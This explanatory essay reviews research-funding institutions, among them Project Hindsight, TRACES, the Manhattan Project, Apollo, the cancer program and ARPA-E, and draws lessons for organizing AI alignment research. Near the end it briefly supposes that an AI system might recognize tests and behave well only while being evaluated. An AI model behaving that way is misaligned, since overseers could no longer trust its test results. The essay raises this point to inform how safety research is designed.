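# Which Institutional Designs Have Produced Progress on Hard, Goal-Directed Research, and What This Implies for AI Alignment

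## How can anyone tell whether an institution sped up research?

People judge goal-directed research by whether it reaches an outcome they named in advance, though nobody knows the route when the work begins. Such research produced the atomic bomb and the moon landing. Governments, firms and charities have organized it in many ways, from secret wartime laboratories to cash prizes to long fellowships for scientists who follow their own ideas. Several of these arrangements have had famous successes, but it is harder to establish whether the arrangements caused them. Economists, historians and officials have argued about this since the Second World War.

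Alignment researchers try to make AI systems, including ones more capable than people, reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. They don't agree on how to do this. Unlike the atomic bomb and moon landing projects, they also lack a result that everyone would recognize as success. Anyone who hopes to copy an institution from physics or spaceflight therefore needs to know what that institution contributed.

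### Grants, peer review and mission agencies

Academic scientists depend heavily on grants. A grant is money a funder gives toward a proposed research project, usually for a few years, without requiring a particular result. Many funders choose among proposals by peer review, in which outside experts score the applications and the funder supports the highest-scoring ones until the budget runs out.

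The National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government's general science funder, works largely this way. Melissa Flagg, a former Pentagon research official, explains in the Stimson Center's *The Defense Research Funding Environment* that the NSF exists to support new knowledge and maintain the supply of scientists and engineers. The Defense Department, NASA and the Department of Energy are mission agencies, public bodies that fund research to serve a stated practical purpose. *Research Funding as an Investment* (1986), a memorandum from the Office of Technology Assessment, then Congress's advisory office on technology, gives budget figures for 1985. The NSF expected to spend $1.3 billion on basic research and $78 million on applied research. The Defense Department expected to spend $0.9 billion on basic research, $2.4 billion on applied research and more than $30 billion on development.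 So mission agencies do fund basic science, sometimes a lot of it, but alongside a much larger body of work intended for a specific customer.

Labels like "mission agency" cover a good deal of variation. Four choices describe a design more exactly: who picks the problem, who picks the people, how anyone judges progress, and when the money stops. Under an ordinary grant, the scientist picks the problem and reviewers decide whom to fund. Reviewers judge progress mostly from publications, when the scientist applies again. The money stops on the date in the award letter, whether or not the idea worked. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes the ARPA model, in which a temporary program manager has a large say in all four choices. The sponsor of an open prize picks the problem and the test of success, lets anyone try, and leaves competitors to decide when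 to stop spending their own money.

Successful institutions tend to be unusual in several of these ways at once, so we can seldom tell from their records which choice mattered. Even if someone proved that an ARPA-style agency outperforms peer review, a government would still not know whether to copy the agency's managers, deadlines or freedom to hire.

### Why the record is hard to read

Research pays off very unevenly. Azoulay and colleagues point out that one success can justify many failures in a program of long-term, high-risk bets, and that politicians have to decide on a program's future before anyone can measure how often one-in-a-thousand ideas turn up.

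When breakthroughs are rare, chance can make the weaker of two programs look better. Suppose a program funds 20 projects, each with an independent 2 percent chance of a breakthrough. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.98^20, or about 67 percent. A program twice as good, with a 4 percent chance per project, would still have a 44 percent chance of producing no breakthroughs. In about one in seven such pairings, the weaker program has a breakthrough and the stronger one has none. To tell the two apart by the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference), an evaluator would need more than 1,100 projects from each.

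Few agencies have funded that many comparable projects. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), founded in 1958 and the original ARPA, gets credit for helping develop the internet and GPS. ARPA-E, its energy counterpart, received its first money in 2009 and had no success on that scale by 2018, according to Azoulay and colleagues, all of whom had worked on a National Academies review of the agency. Nine years without such a success is weak evidence either way. Evaluators fall back on counting patents and publications, which are proxies for the outcome people want, and researchers can end up working toward the proxies instead.

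People also tend to draw lessons only from the institutions that lasted, a mistake called survivorship bias. A historian who finds strong-willed directors at nine of ten celebrated laboratories learns little about whether such directors help until someone checks the laboratories that closed. Institutions often publicize their own successes. For its 50th anniversary, DARPA commissioned a report that highlighted stealth aircraft, GPS and the internet. Outsiders have more trouble compiling a list of failures. As of 2018, Azoulay and colleagues knew of only two academic researchers who had ever worked in DARPA's internal archives.

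An agency can also raise its success rate by picking problems that other people have nearly solved, which looks like competence from outside. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), a Pentagon study of where the ideas in modern weapons came from, gives some evidence of how much difficulty varies. A new howitzer, lighter than its predecessor and with about 40 percent more range, needed five to seven technical advances. The step from the Minuteman I missile to the Minuteman II, which the Pentagon's analysts considered a somewhat comparable gain in effectiveness, needed about 50. If programs were judged only by the improvements they delivered, these two would rate about the same.

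Even an evaluator with data on thousands of projects, including failures, and a fair measure of difficulty would still lack the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the institution. If a company would have made the same discovery two years later, the institution's contribution was two years. If the institution hired scientists away from more valuable work, its contribution could be negative. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), a policy group, still lists how to construct credible counterfactuals for public funding decisions among the foundational questions in its research agenda.

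Economists can estimate how one additional grant affects the scientist who receives it by comparing applicants who barely won with applicants who barely lost, assuming the two groups were otherwise alike. This method is much less informative about the effect of a whole institution, because there is no group of similar countries in which half founded an agency like DARPA and half did not.

Estimating the economic returns on research doesn't settle the question either. By the 1980s economists had estimated that private research and development returned more than 20 percent a year to the firms that paid for it and more than 40 percent to society. Outside some applied programs in agriculture, aeronautics and energy, they could not show comparable returns on federal spending, and sometimes could not show any. The Office of Technology Assessment attributed this partly to the fact that nearly two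 thirds of the federal applied research budget went toward public goods such as defense and health, which have no market price. The estimates were also averages over past spending, whereas legislators need to know the return on additional spending. After reviewing the methods, the office recommended expert judgment and open discussion over economic formulas. This is sensible advice, but the experts would still have to interpret the same unclear record.

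### Project Hindsight and TRACES

In two American studies of the 1960s, investigators instead started from finished innovations and traced the ideas in them back to earlier and earlier sources. Both studies bore on a political question being debated at the time, which was how much the government should spend on undirected research, done to understand something with no application in view.

The Pentagon ordered Project Hindsight in July 1965. It estimated that it had spent about $10 billion on science and technology since 1945, and critics were asking whether it could leave some of that to NASA and the NSF. Teams of military and civilian scientists and engineers studied 20 weapon systems and pieces of equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, two sea mines, a cargo aircraft and a navigation satellite. Each team identified what was new compared with the previous generation of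 the same equipment, asked the engineers where they got each new idea, and traced it from source to source until they reached the originator. In about three months per system, the teams documented 710 "events", each consisting of a novel idea and the work that first tested it.

They classed 91 percent of the events as technology and 9 percent as science. Undirected science accounted for about two events, or 0.3 percent of the total. About 61 percent of events aimed to meet a specific weapon requirement. Basic research commissioned to solve a particular problem reached a weapon about nine years after it was conceived, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering concluded that military research is most likely to be used when someone deliberately connects it to a military problem.

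The NSF, whose job was to fund undirected research, sponsored a reply. The IIT Research Institute's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES, traced the origins of five innovations: magnetic ferrites (the material of early computer memories), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, a chemical technique for trapping reactive molecules in a frozen solid. The ferrite history starts with crystal chemistry in 1895, runs through telephone engineering, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, and ends with computers in the early 1950s. About 70 percent of the events in the five histories were "nonmission" research, which scientists had done for the sake of knowledge. The institute concluded that all five innovations originated in such research.

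| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Defense Department | National Science Foundation |
| Sample | 20 military systems, most of them upgrades | 5 new civilian innovations |
| Look-back | To about 1945; to 1935 for some science | To the 1850s |
| End of the count | Continues through engineering development | First introduction of the innovation |
| Undirected or nonmission share | 0.3 percent of 710 events | About 70 percent of events |

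The look-back period explains part of the gap. TRACES dated 70 percent of nonmission events to at least 20 years before the innovation appeared, compared with 38 percent of mission-oriented events. A study that looked back only 20 years would therefore have included 30 percent of the nonmission events and 62 percent of the mission-oriented ones.

But the window explains only part of the difference between TRACES and Hindsight. Applying the window to the TRACES events lowers the nonmission share from 70 percent to between 41 and 53 percent, depending on how many of the late development events fall inside it. That is still more than a hundred times the Hindsight figure, so the rest of the difference must come from what the investigators counted.

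Hindsight's comparison with a predecessor probably mattered most, because it left out any science that both generations of a missile relied on, however essential. Project Hindsight reports that 84 percent of the technology events drew directly on nineteenth-century theory, came from trial and error, or needed no scientific explanation. Much of that theory began as undirected research, but none of it could count as an event. The Pentagon's analysts acknowledged this. They suggested that a major payoff of undirected science came through what engineers learned as undergraduates, which no event recorded. They also expected that a study of the first atomic bomb would instead have shown a few very large contributions from Einstein, Fermi and a handful of other physicists.

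The two groups also sorted research differently. Hindsight reserved "undirected" for work that was not clearly part of a larger program under a mission agency, while the TRACES teams classified work by the researcher's motive. A physicist's curiosity-driven study of crystals within a Navy program could therefore fall into opposite categories in the two studies. The TRACES teams had looser written rules for classifying research.

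Finally, Hindsight gave every event the same weight, so the transistor counted for as much as a better way to weld aluminum. The analysts defended this by arguing that each advance was necessary, since a transistor is of little use to a missile's computer if the other components are bulky and leaky. Even if that is true, the advances may not have been equally hard to replace, which is the counterfactual problem again. If a second team would have solved the welding problem within the year and nobody else was close to the transistor, the transistor work added far more.

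*H – Project Hindsight Versus Traces* (Lane, 2023) continues the dispute, siding with the Pentagon and accusing the NSF of using unscientific studies to discredit an objective analysis. The complaint has some merit, since five innovations are a thin sample and the NSF had an interest in the result. But the Pentagon had an interest too, and its method gave undirected research very little chance of being counted. The findings are compatible if each is limited to what its evidence supports. Over a decade or two, improvements to an existing kind of machine draw their new ideas almost entirely from people who know what the machine needs, while new kinds of machine rest on older work that nobody did with them in mind. Hindsight's own investigators said that their results did not call into question the value of undirected science over 50 years or more.

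Project Retrosight, a later medical study by RAND Europe and Brunel University, avoided one of the defects by starting from grants, so projects that led nowhere could stay in the sample. It followed 29 heart and stroke research projects in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. An international panel of experts then rated the case studies for impact, according to RAND's *New Report Helps Inform Decisions about How Science Should Be Funded* (2011). According to a summary by SSTI, an American innovation-policy organization, basic research had more academic impact and clinical research had more impact on society over 15 to 20 years. This agrees with Hindsight, but it covers a similar span of years, so it cannot test the claim TRACES made.

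Hindsight's teams also reported two findings about institutions, which got less attention than the argument over basic science. First, universities, companies and military laboratories each contributed useful events roughly in proportion to the applied research money they received, so no type of organization stood out as more efficient. The productive university work came from places such as the Instrumentation Laboratory at MIT, where scientists worked close to engineers. Second, a significant number of important scientific contributions came from people outside the recognized experts of the day. In the cases the teams examined, the researcher's peers had disagreed about the merit of the approach, and the researcher had left the group and found another funder. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering took this as an argument for keeping several sources of money in every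 field. That inference is reasonable, but the teams traced only research that had ended up in a weapon, so they could not count the researchers who broke with their peers, found new money and were wrong.

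## When have large, urgent government programs reached their goals?

Pursuing several lines of research at once is expensive, and the US government has rarely paid for it as freely as it did in the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program that built the atomic bomb. Politicians have since cited the project, often together with the Apollo moon landings, when they wanted quick progress on other problems. In 1971 President Nixon called for the "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon" to be turned on cancer (Kantor and Whalley, *Moonshot*, 2023). Congress passed the National Cancer Act that December. In 1990 the government began the Human Genome Project, an attempt to read all three billion letters of human DNA.

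| | Manhattan Project (1942–46) | Apollo (1960–73) | War on cancer (from 1971) | Human Genome Project (1990–2003) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science at the start | Physicists understood fission but had no chain reaction | Engineers could reach orbit; the physics of the trip was known | Nobody could explain in general why cells turn cancerous | Biologists could read DNA, slowly and at high cost |
| Goal | A usable bomb, before Germany had one | People on the moon and safely back by the end of the 1960s | The "conquest" of cancer | The human sequence within 15 years |
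| Money | $22 billion (2008 dollars) | $98 billion (2008 dollars) | National Cancer Institute budget up from about $0.2 billion in 1971 to $1 billion in 1980 | About $2.7 billion (1991 dollars) |
| Authority | One general, with almost no questions from Congress | NASA, directing private contractors | An institute director with direct access to the president; independent scientists did much of the research | Two US agencies and foreign partners; a few large centers did most of the sequencing |
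| Outcome | Bombs in July and August 1945 | Landing in July 1969 | Death rate higher in 1991 than in 1971; about a third lower since 1991 | Essentially complete sequence in 2003, two years early |

A large budget was not enough for a program to reach its goals. In *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, the Congressional Research Service compares the Manhattan Project and Apollo with federal energy research after the 1973 oil embargo. From 1975 to 1980 the energy programs spent about $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars, the same as Apollo's yearly average, and over 35 years they spent more than Apollo did in total. Most observers consider them less successful than the other two. They took a smaller share of the economy, 0.1 percent of GDP in their peak year compared with 0.4 percent for each of the others. But they also had several, sometimes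 conflicting, goals (diverse sources of energy, commercial viability, a cleaner environment), and their results had to appeal to private buyers.

### How the Manhattan Project got its bomb material

By 1940 physicists knew that splitting a uranium atom with a neutron released energy and more neutrons, which could split more atoms. Much else about building a bomb was guesswork. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) describes a meeting in October 1942 at which General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge, asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb would need. They said their estimate was good to within a factor of ten. If they estimated 100 pounds of plutonium, the right amount could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000 pounds, and Groves felt like a caterer who had to be ready for anywhere between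 ten and a thousand guests.

Two materials looked usable for an atomic bomb, uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.72 percent of natural uranium and is chemically almost identical to the rest, so engineers had to separate it by a slight difference in mass. Chemists could separate plutonium from uranium fairly easily, but engineers first had to make it in a nuclear reactor, and almost nobody knew anything about its properties.

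In May 1942 James Conant, one of the scientists overseeing the atomic bomb work, counted five routes to bomb material that looked equally promising. Three led to uranium and two to plutonium, according to Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called "best practices" for management* (2020). Conant expected unforeseeable delays to make their finishing dates differ by six months or a year, so dropping some early might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Ord (2022) lists four techniques for separating uranium and two types of reactor for making plutonium.

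The Manhattan Project's leaders dropped some production methods but continued to pursue both uranium and plutonium. One plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated out the lighter uranium needed for a bomb by using magnets, which bend the paths of lighter charged atoms more sharply. Another pumped uranium gas through porous barriers, which lighter molecules cross slightly faster. At Hanford, Washington, the chemical company DuPont built reactors to make plutonium. To save time, the project skipped the usual pilot stage, and DuPont designed and built its plant while researchers were still working out the science.

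By the spring of 1944 neither uranium process had delivered enough enrichment. In June Robert Oppenheimer, director of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, suggested adding thermal diffusion, which relies on lighter atoms drifting toward heat. The project had initially passed over this method as less promising, but the physicist Philip Abelson had kept developing it for the Navy. Oppenheimer saw that it could enrich the uranium slightly before the other methods enriched it further. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant. By April 1945 the production managers had settled on the best sequence, in which uranium went through thermal diffusion, then the gas plant, then the magnets. Lenfle thinks the change very probably saved the uranium route.

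### The 1944 crisis at Los Alamos

Los Alamos also pursued several approaches in parallel. Its top priority was the gun design, in which conventional explosives fire one piece of bomb material into another. A small group worked on implosion, in which explosives surrounding a core compress it, and an even smaller group studied the hydrogen bomb. Most of the gun work was on plutonium, because a working plutonium gun would need only minor changes to use uranium.

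Implosion started as the backup, but the mathematician John von Neumann worked out that strong, even pressure would let a bomb use less material and plutonium that was less pure, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Oppenheimer therefore began to strengthen the implosion group before anyone knew how much the laboratory would need it.

In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor. This plutonium's atoms split spontaneously at five times the rate of earlier samples made in a cyclotron. The resulting neutrons would start the chain reaction before the two pieces of a gun-type bomb came together, and the bomb would fizzle. Measurements through July confirmed the result. The project now had no working design for a plutonium bomb and too little enriched uranium for the gun design.

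Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory in two weeks. The uranium gun was well advanced and needed mainly engineering, so most of the staff could move to implosion, with new committees to coordinate them. In case the measurements were wrong, he proposed in a July 18 letter to Groves that the laboratory stop work on the plutonium gun in a way that would let it resume during the next month with no more than a month's delay.

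The move to implosion required nuclear physicists to work on hydrodynamics, which they knew less well. The core had to collapse with near-perfect symmetry, which nobody had achieved before. Different teams worked on the same questions using overlapping methods, and the laboratory froze the design around the end of February 1945. The test on July 16 released energy equal to about 20,000 tons of TNT.

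The work did not go according to plan, and the project cost $2.2 billion through 1946, while an early estimate had put the cost through 1944 at about $148 million. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding without knowing what the money was for. If managers had needed to defend each overrun in public, they would have found it much harder to continue work on a second material and a second bomb design.

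### When parallel approaches pay

In the 1950s, economists at RAND, a research organization that advised the Air Force, turned the bomb project's strategy into a general argument. Suppose three independent routes to a goal each have a 30 percent chance of working. The chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34 percent, so the chance that at least one works is 66 percent. A fourth route raises that to 76 percent and a fifth to 83 percent. Each new route costs about as much as the one before but adds less, which fits RAND's conclusion that the benefit falls off quickly after three or four.

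The calculation assumes that the three routes are independent. Suppose instead that they all rest on one assumption, which has a 40 percent chance of being true. If it is true, each route independently has a 75 percent chance of working, and if it is false, all of them fail. Each route still has a 30 percent chance overall (0.4 × 0.75), so a funder looking only at the individual odds would see no difference between the two portfolios. But the chance that at least one route works is now 0.4 × (1 − 0.25³), or about 39 percent, and adding more routes that share the assumption cannot raise it above 40 percent.

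The Manhattan Project pursued two routes to a bomb, and their risks were fairly independent. The main difficulty with uranium was separating its isotopes, while the main difficulty with plutonium was how little anyone knew about it, so a setback with one gave little reason to doubt the other. Both bombs depended on a chain reaction being possible, but Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced one in December 1942, before most of the construction. It makes sense to test a shared assumption early, because if it is false, the money spent on every route is wasted.

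The calculation also treats each route as a separate success or failure, but the managers of the uranium plants combined processes that had each fallen short. They could do this because every process increased the proportion of uranium-235 in the uranium, so the output of one could feed the next. Partial progress on the gun and implosion bombs could not have been combined in this way.

Richard Nelson, one of the RAND economists, also specified that the strategy makes sense only when researchers know too little to pick a winner and have too little time to try the routes one after another. If time is less pressing, he argued in 1959, it is better to do more background research before developing anything.

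### Apollo and the Human Genome Project

When President Kennedy set the goal of a moon landing in May 1961, the United States had put one astronaut into space, for about 15 minutes. NASA was far from having the necessary equipment, but it knew fairly well what the equipment had to do. Its engineers compared three flight plans, mostly on paper, and in 1962 chose the one in which a small lander descends from a mother ship orbiting the moon. They could pick one main plan because they could calculate fuel, weight and trajectories in advance. Groves could not make comparable calculations for plutonium. The rest of the work was engineering on an enormous scale. Employment at NASA's contractors rose from 30,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, and universities accounted for only 1.7 percent of the program's workforce.

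The Human Genome Project had an even clearer measure of progress, because planners could count the letters of DNA read, the errors and the cost per letter. By 1990 biologists had been reading DNA for more than a decade, a few hundred letters at a time. They needed to read it much faster and more cheaply, then assemble the fragments correctly. They practiced on smaller genomes, such as those of yeast and a roundworm. From 1998 a private company, Celera, competed with the public project. The public project had committed to releasing its data quickly, and Mowery, Nelson and Martin, in *Technology policy and global warming*, credit its funders with keeping an important new body of knowledge open to a wide range of companies.

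The planners of the Human Genome Project chose a goal they could reach. They wanted the sequence because they expected it to help explain and treat disease, but they did not promise any cures by 2005. They also defined "complete" practically. The 2003 sequence left out about 8 percent of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the machines of the time could not read, and another group filled these in in 2022. The medical benefits came more slowly than many supporters had predicted, but later researchers could use the sequence regardless.

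### The war on cancer

The National Cancer Act of 1971 was ambitious and had political support. It made the director of the National Cancer Institute a presidential appointee, let the director send budget requests straight to the president, and authorized about $1.6 billion over three years. But cancer is more than a hundred diseases, and no one knew at the time what generally turns a normal cell into a cancerous one. The institute had invested heavily in a search for viruses that cause human cancer, but viruses turned out to cause only a minority of cases. A discovery that planners in 1971 could not have scheduled led biologists toward damaged genes as a general explanation. In 1976, researchers studying a chicken virus found that its cancer-causing gene was a copy of one that healthy birds carry.

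In the decades after the act, doctors learned to cure most testicular cancers and most childhood leukemia, partly by building on work that predated it. But the age-adjusted cancer death rate for the whole population kept rising until 1991, and much of the fall since then comes from people smoking less. President Obama began a new cancer "moonshot" in 2016, and President Biden renewed it in 2022. Issues in Science and Technology's *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?* likens Obama's initiative to Nixon's in many respects and asks whether such large commitments have brought proportionate benefits.

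The program did not achieve the outcome its supporters named, at least in its first 20 years. It may still have been worth the money, because the biology the institute paid for contributed to later drugs, though nobody knows how much later those drugs would have arrived without it. But even with more money and a more powerful director, the problem still required scientific discoveries, not just engineering.

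### The wartime research office, and what the economic studies measure

The early atomic work belonged to a larger organization, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which handed it to the Army in 1943. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how the OSRD worked. It grew out of a committee of scientists that the engineer Vannevar Bush persuaded President Roosevelt to set up in June 1940 to work on military problems. The committee started with eight people and decided to hire universities and companies on contract instead of running its own laboratories, which was a radical step at the time. Officials chose problems together with the military, and divisions led by experts placed the contracts. The staff then helped move successful devices into factories and the field. In total, the OSRD spent more than $536 million on over 2,500 contracts,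 for work that included radar, shells that exploded near their targets, mass-produced penicillin and malaria treatments.

*Crisis Innovation* (2022), an overview by Gross and Sampat, describes this as many moonshots at once, managed from the center. This record is arguably better evidence than the atomic bomb, because an organization that succeeds on dozens of problems is less likely to have been lucky. However, the problems were mostly applied, and Conant said research in a crisis has to draw on "the basic knowledge at hand". Gross and Sampat also warn that much of the history comes from people who ran the office and had policies to promote.

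The National Bureau of Economic Research's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020) summarizes how the same economists estimated the office's effect on later invention. They compared American patenting in the technologies the office had supported with British and French patenting in the same technologies. By 1970 the American figure was more than 50 percent higher. They also compared US counties that had received much of the money with those that had received little. Patenting in the heavily funded counties surged during the war, fell back afterward, and then grew for decades. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2023), which summarizes a later version of the study, reports that doubling the office-funded share of a local industry's patents was associated with 30 percent more patents by 1970. Growth was strongest where inventors had been active before the war, so the office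 seems to have enlarged existing clusters more than it created new ones.

Kantor and Whalley found much less when they studied NASA. NASA gave contracts to places that were already good at space technology and might have grown anyway, so a simple comparison would mislead. They instead used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to list what a space program needs, then searched American patents from before 1958 for counties and industries that already specialized in it. They tracked manufacturing in those places and others from 1947 to 1992. In the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), an interview about the published results, Kantor puts growth in the favored industries at 35 to 50 percent. Other industries in the same county did not benefit, and neither did neighboring counties. Each dollar of NASA spending raised output by about 30 cents, compared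 with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general, according to Florida State University (2026), where Kantor teaches.

The 30-cent figure is uncertain, since the 2023 working paper had put it at about $1.60. Both versions found no sign of technology spreading to neighboring firms, but the data leave out NASA's own research centers, its university grants and any effects outside manufacturing.

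These studies measure economic spillovers, not whether a program reached its goal. NASA landed people on the moon regardless of the effect on nearby factories, and a program could start a whole industry while failing at its mission. Whalley concludes that people should judge a mission by how much they value completing it. The encouraging patent figures and the discouraging multiplier are therefore weak evidence about whether a large program would succeed in making AI safe.

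### Why the moon was easier than the ghetto

In his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto*, Nelson, the economist who had written about parallel approaches, took up the common question of why a country that could land astronauts on the moon could not fix the schools and poverty of its inner cities. Many people blamed a lack of political will or bad organization. Nelson thought a lack of knowledge also mattered. Engineers knew how to work toward a moon landing, but nobody knew how to reliably teach children whom the schools were failing, and even a determined government cannot order people to apply knowledge they don't have. Nelson (2011), in *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*, still saw the same unevenness, with great advances against many diseases and little progress in how to educate children.

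According to the lecture slides *The uneven evolution of human know how*, a strong underlying science helps people in a practical field distinguish good performance from bad and learn from experiments and simple models. For example, a rocket engineer can run an engine on a test stand and trust that it will behave much the same in flight, whereas a teaching method that works in one school may fail in the next for reasons nobody can identify. The slides include vaccines as an exception because they advanced after Pasteur and Koch on fairly shallow science. Researchers could see whether vaccinated people fell ill, which suggests that reliable feedback can sometimes make up for limited theory.

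Mowery, Nelson and Martin raise a different objection in their essay on climate change. They accept that the problem is urgent but think the Manhattan and Apollo programs are the wrong model for solving it. The government ran both programs and was their only customer, so it did not have to persuade anyone else to use a bomb or a lunar lander, and cost hardly mattered. Power companies, carmakers and farmers around the world will have to be persuaded to adopt clean energy, and they will compare it with equipment they already trust. The technology will also keep improving for decades as they use it. A single central program aimed at one breakthrough would therefore be a poor fit. The three economists prefer several competing sources of funding, wide sharing of results and policies that increase demand for the technology.

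### A Manhattan Project for AI safety?

In May 2023 two writers proposed a Manhattan Project for AI safety. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) based its case on the speed of AI progress. Within two years, forecasters had moved their expected date for an AI system that could match a typical college-educated person on most tasks from about 2040 to 2026. Systems able to automate AI research might then lead quickly to superintelligence. Salon's *Why we need a "Manhattan Project" for A.I. safety* (2023) warned that such AI could be humanity's final invention.

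Others have instead applied the phrase "Manhattan Project" to the race to build advanced AI. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a Manhattan-style program to acquire advanced AI first, and in 2025 the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons (2026) recounts in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. Chessen and Martell (2025) also wanted a national program to build artificial general intelligence, but considered Apollo the better model because it involved more of society.

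Much of the criticism is about these plans to build powerful AI. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety warned that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence could backfire (Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*). An opinion piece in Common Dreams presents the original project as a warning about secrecy and science in the service of state power. A program devoted to safety could avoid some of these objections, though perhaps not all. Its researchers would want access to the most capable systems, and a government that brought together those systems and the people who understand them would also be well equipped to build stronger ones.

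The historical record supports the advocates on one important point. If very capable AI may arrive soon and alignment researchers can't tell which approach will work, both of Nelson's conditions for parallel approaches hold. A government could pay for several serious attempts at once, including some that each looked unlikely to succeed, and move people between them as results came in, as Oppenheimer did in 1944. Scattered grants make this difficult because no one has the authority to end one project and reassign its staff to another.

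The comparison is weaker on the science. In 1942 physicists' estimates were wrong by large factors, but they knew which quantities they had to measure, and each measurement narrowed the possible designs. Alignment researchers have no comparable theory for calculating whether a method that works on today's systems will work on much more capable ones. In this respect, alignment resembles curing cancer in 1971 more than reaching the moon in 1961. Researchers also cannot tell from trials alone whether a method has succeeded, because an AI system that behaves well in every trial may behave differently once people rely on it.

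Parallel approaches to alignment may also share a cause of failure. If several teams use different training methods but all judge them by how a model behaves in tests, and the model can recognize the tests, every team may wrongly report success. In the example above, their chance of success would be closer to 39 percent than 66 percent, even if the methods had nothing else in common. Reducing this risk would require funding some teams that check alignment in a different way.

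The customer problem is smaller for AI alignment than for climate change. AI companies would have to adopt whatever the program discovered, and they might resist a method that made their products slower or less capable. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced systems, and a government can regulate those companies more easily than every power station and farm in the world.

Secrecy involves a harder trade-off. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep their work secret, and in some fields these orders covered up to 90 percent of patent applications. Gross and Sampat describe research by Gross, who found that the policy mostly kept sensitive technology out of public view but also held back later inventors who could have built on it. Alignment methods are most useful if every developer can have them, which is a reason to share them as openly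 as the Human Genome Project shared its results. Details of how to get around a model's safeguards are more like weapons data, so the case for keeping them secret is stronger.

In *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects of the World War* (2023), Gross and Sampat suggest that the broader wartime office is a better analogy than the Manhattan Project for some modern problems. They had in mind the pandemic, when the government ran a Manhattan-style effort for vaccines but had no central effort for dozens of other research problems. The office's methods also suit alignment fairly well. It supported many different projects, used existing laboratories, and did not need a single definition of victory. Its officials did need to know what they wanted from each contract, though, and proposals for big AI projects are often vague about this. Similarly, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*,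 Brundage likes the idea of a "CERN for AI", an international laboratory modeled on the European center for particle physics, but thinks the biggest obstacle is that nobody has written a detailed plan that would make it feasible and fit the interests of companies and countries.

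## What does an empowered program manager add to peer review?

The wartime research office closed soon after the war. The policy scholar William Bonvillian regards DARPA as the heir to its approach of keeping the people who fund new science in close touch with the people who build equipment. The Defense Department created DARPA after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The agency oversaw the American space program until NASA was running, then turned to risky military technology that companies would not pay for. By 2018 it had about 100 program managers and gave outside researchers $3 billion a year, according to Azoulay and colleagues.

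Most admirers of DARPA hope to copy its use of empowered program managers. These managers are scientists and engineers who leave jobs in universities, companies or government for three to five years. Each designs a research program, chooses the teams and can change or end their projects. Peer reviewers, by contrast, usually have no further role after scoring the proposals.

ARPA-E, the energy agency, is a good place to compare peer review with program managers' discretion. Energy research is more exposed to political attack than defense research, so ARPA-E asks outside experts to score every full proposal, but its managers don't have to follow the scores. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) uses ARPA-E's internal records to identify which funded projects would have been rejected if the scores had decided.

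### From workshop to termination

Azoulay and colleagues break the ARPA model into four elements: a flexible organization, programs that managers design themselves, managers' discretion over which projects to fund, and active management of the funded projects. One example is ARPA-E's GRIDS (Grid-Scale Rampable Intermittent Dispatchable Storage) program, which began in 2010 and funded new ways to store electricity. A power grid needs such storage if it is to rely on sun and wind.

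The flexibility comes mostly from having few layers of management and few rules. ARPA-E's director reports directly to the secretary of energy, and all the program managers report to one deputy. The agency can hire outside the usual civil service procedures, so it can recruit quickly and pay more. ARPA-E and DARPA can also write unusual contracts when a standard grant doesn't fit. DARPA managers can get millions of dollars to a research team almost overnight.

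A new manager at ARPA-E arrives without a program and has to invent one. The agency's leaders influence the topic mainly through hiring, such as by recruiting a geologist in the hope of a geothermal program. The manager looks for "white space", the agency's term for a promising technology that other funders have neglected, then holds workshops with researchers and companies and pitches the idea to colleagues. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) reports that former managers thought the worst response to a first pitch was for nobody to challenge it. Designing a program can take 18 months of a three-year term, so most managers create only one. A typical program might give ten teams $3 million each.

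Programs usually have a numerical target. For GRIDS it was $100 per kilowatt-hour of storage capacity, and only teams that projected their technology would reach that cost could get funding. In the same year, ARPA-E put the cost of a lithium-ion battery system for an electric car at $800 to $1,200 per kilowatt-hour. Because the target didn't specify a technology, GRIDS could fund flow batteries, flywheels and an iron-air battery at the same time.

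Applicants to ARPA-E first submit a short concept paper. Outside experts comment on it, and the agency invites the more promising applicants to write a full proposal. Another set of experts scores the proposals, and the applicants can answer the criticism. The program manager then recommends a list of projects to the director, who nearly always accepts it. Through 2015, ARPA-E received more than 10,000 concept papers and encouraged 19 percent of the applicants to continue. It selected 24 percent of full proposals, and the National Academies committee put the overall success rate at 5 percent.

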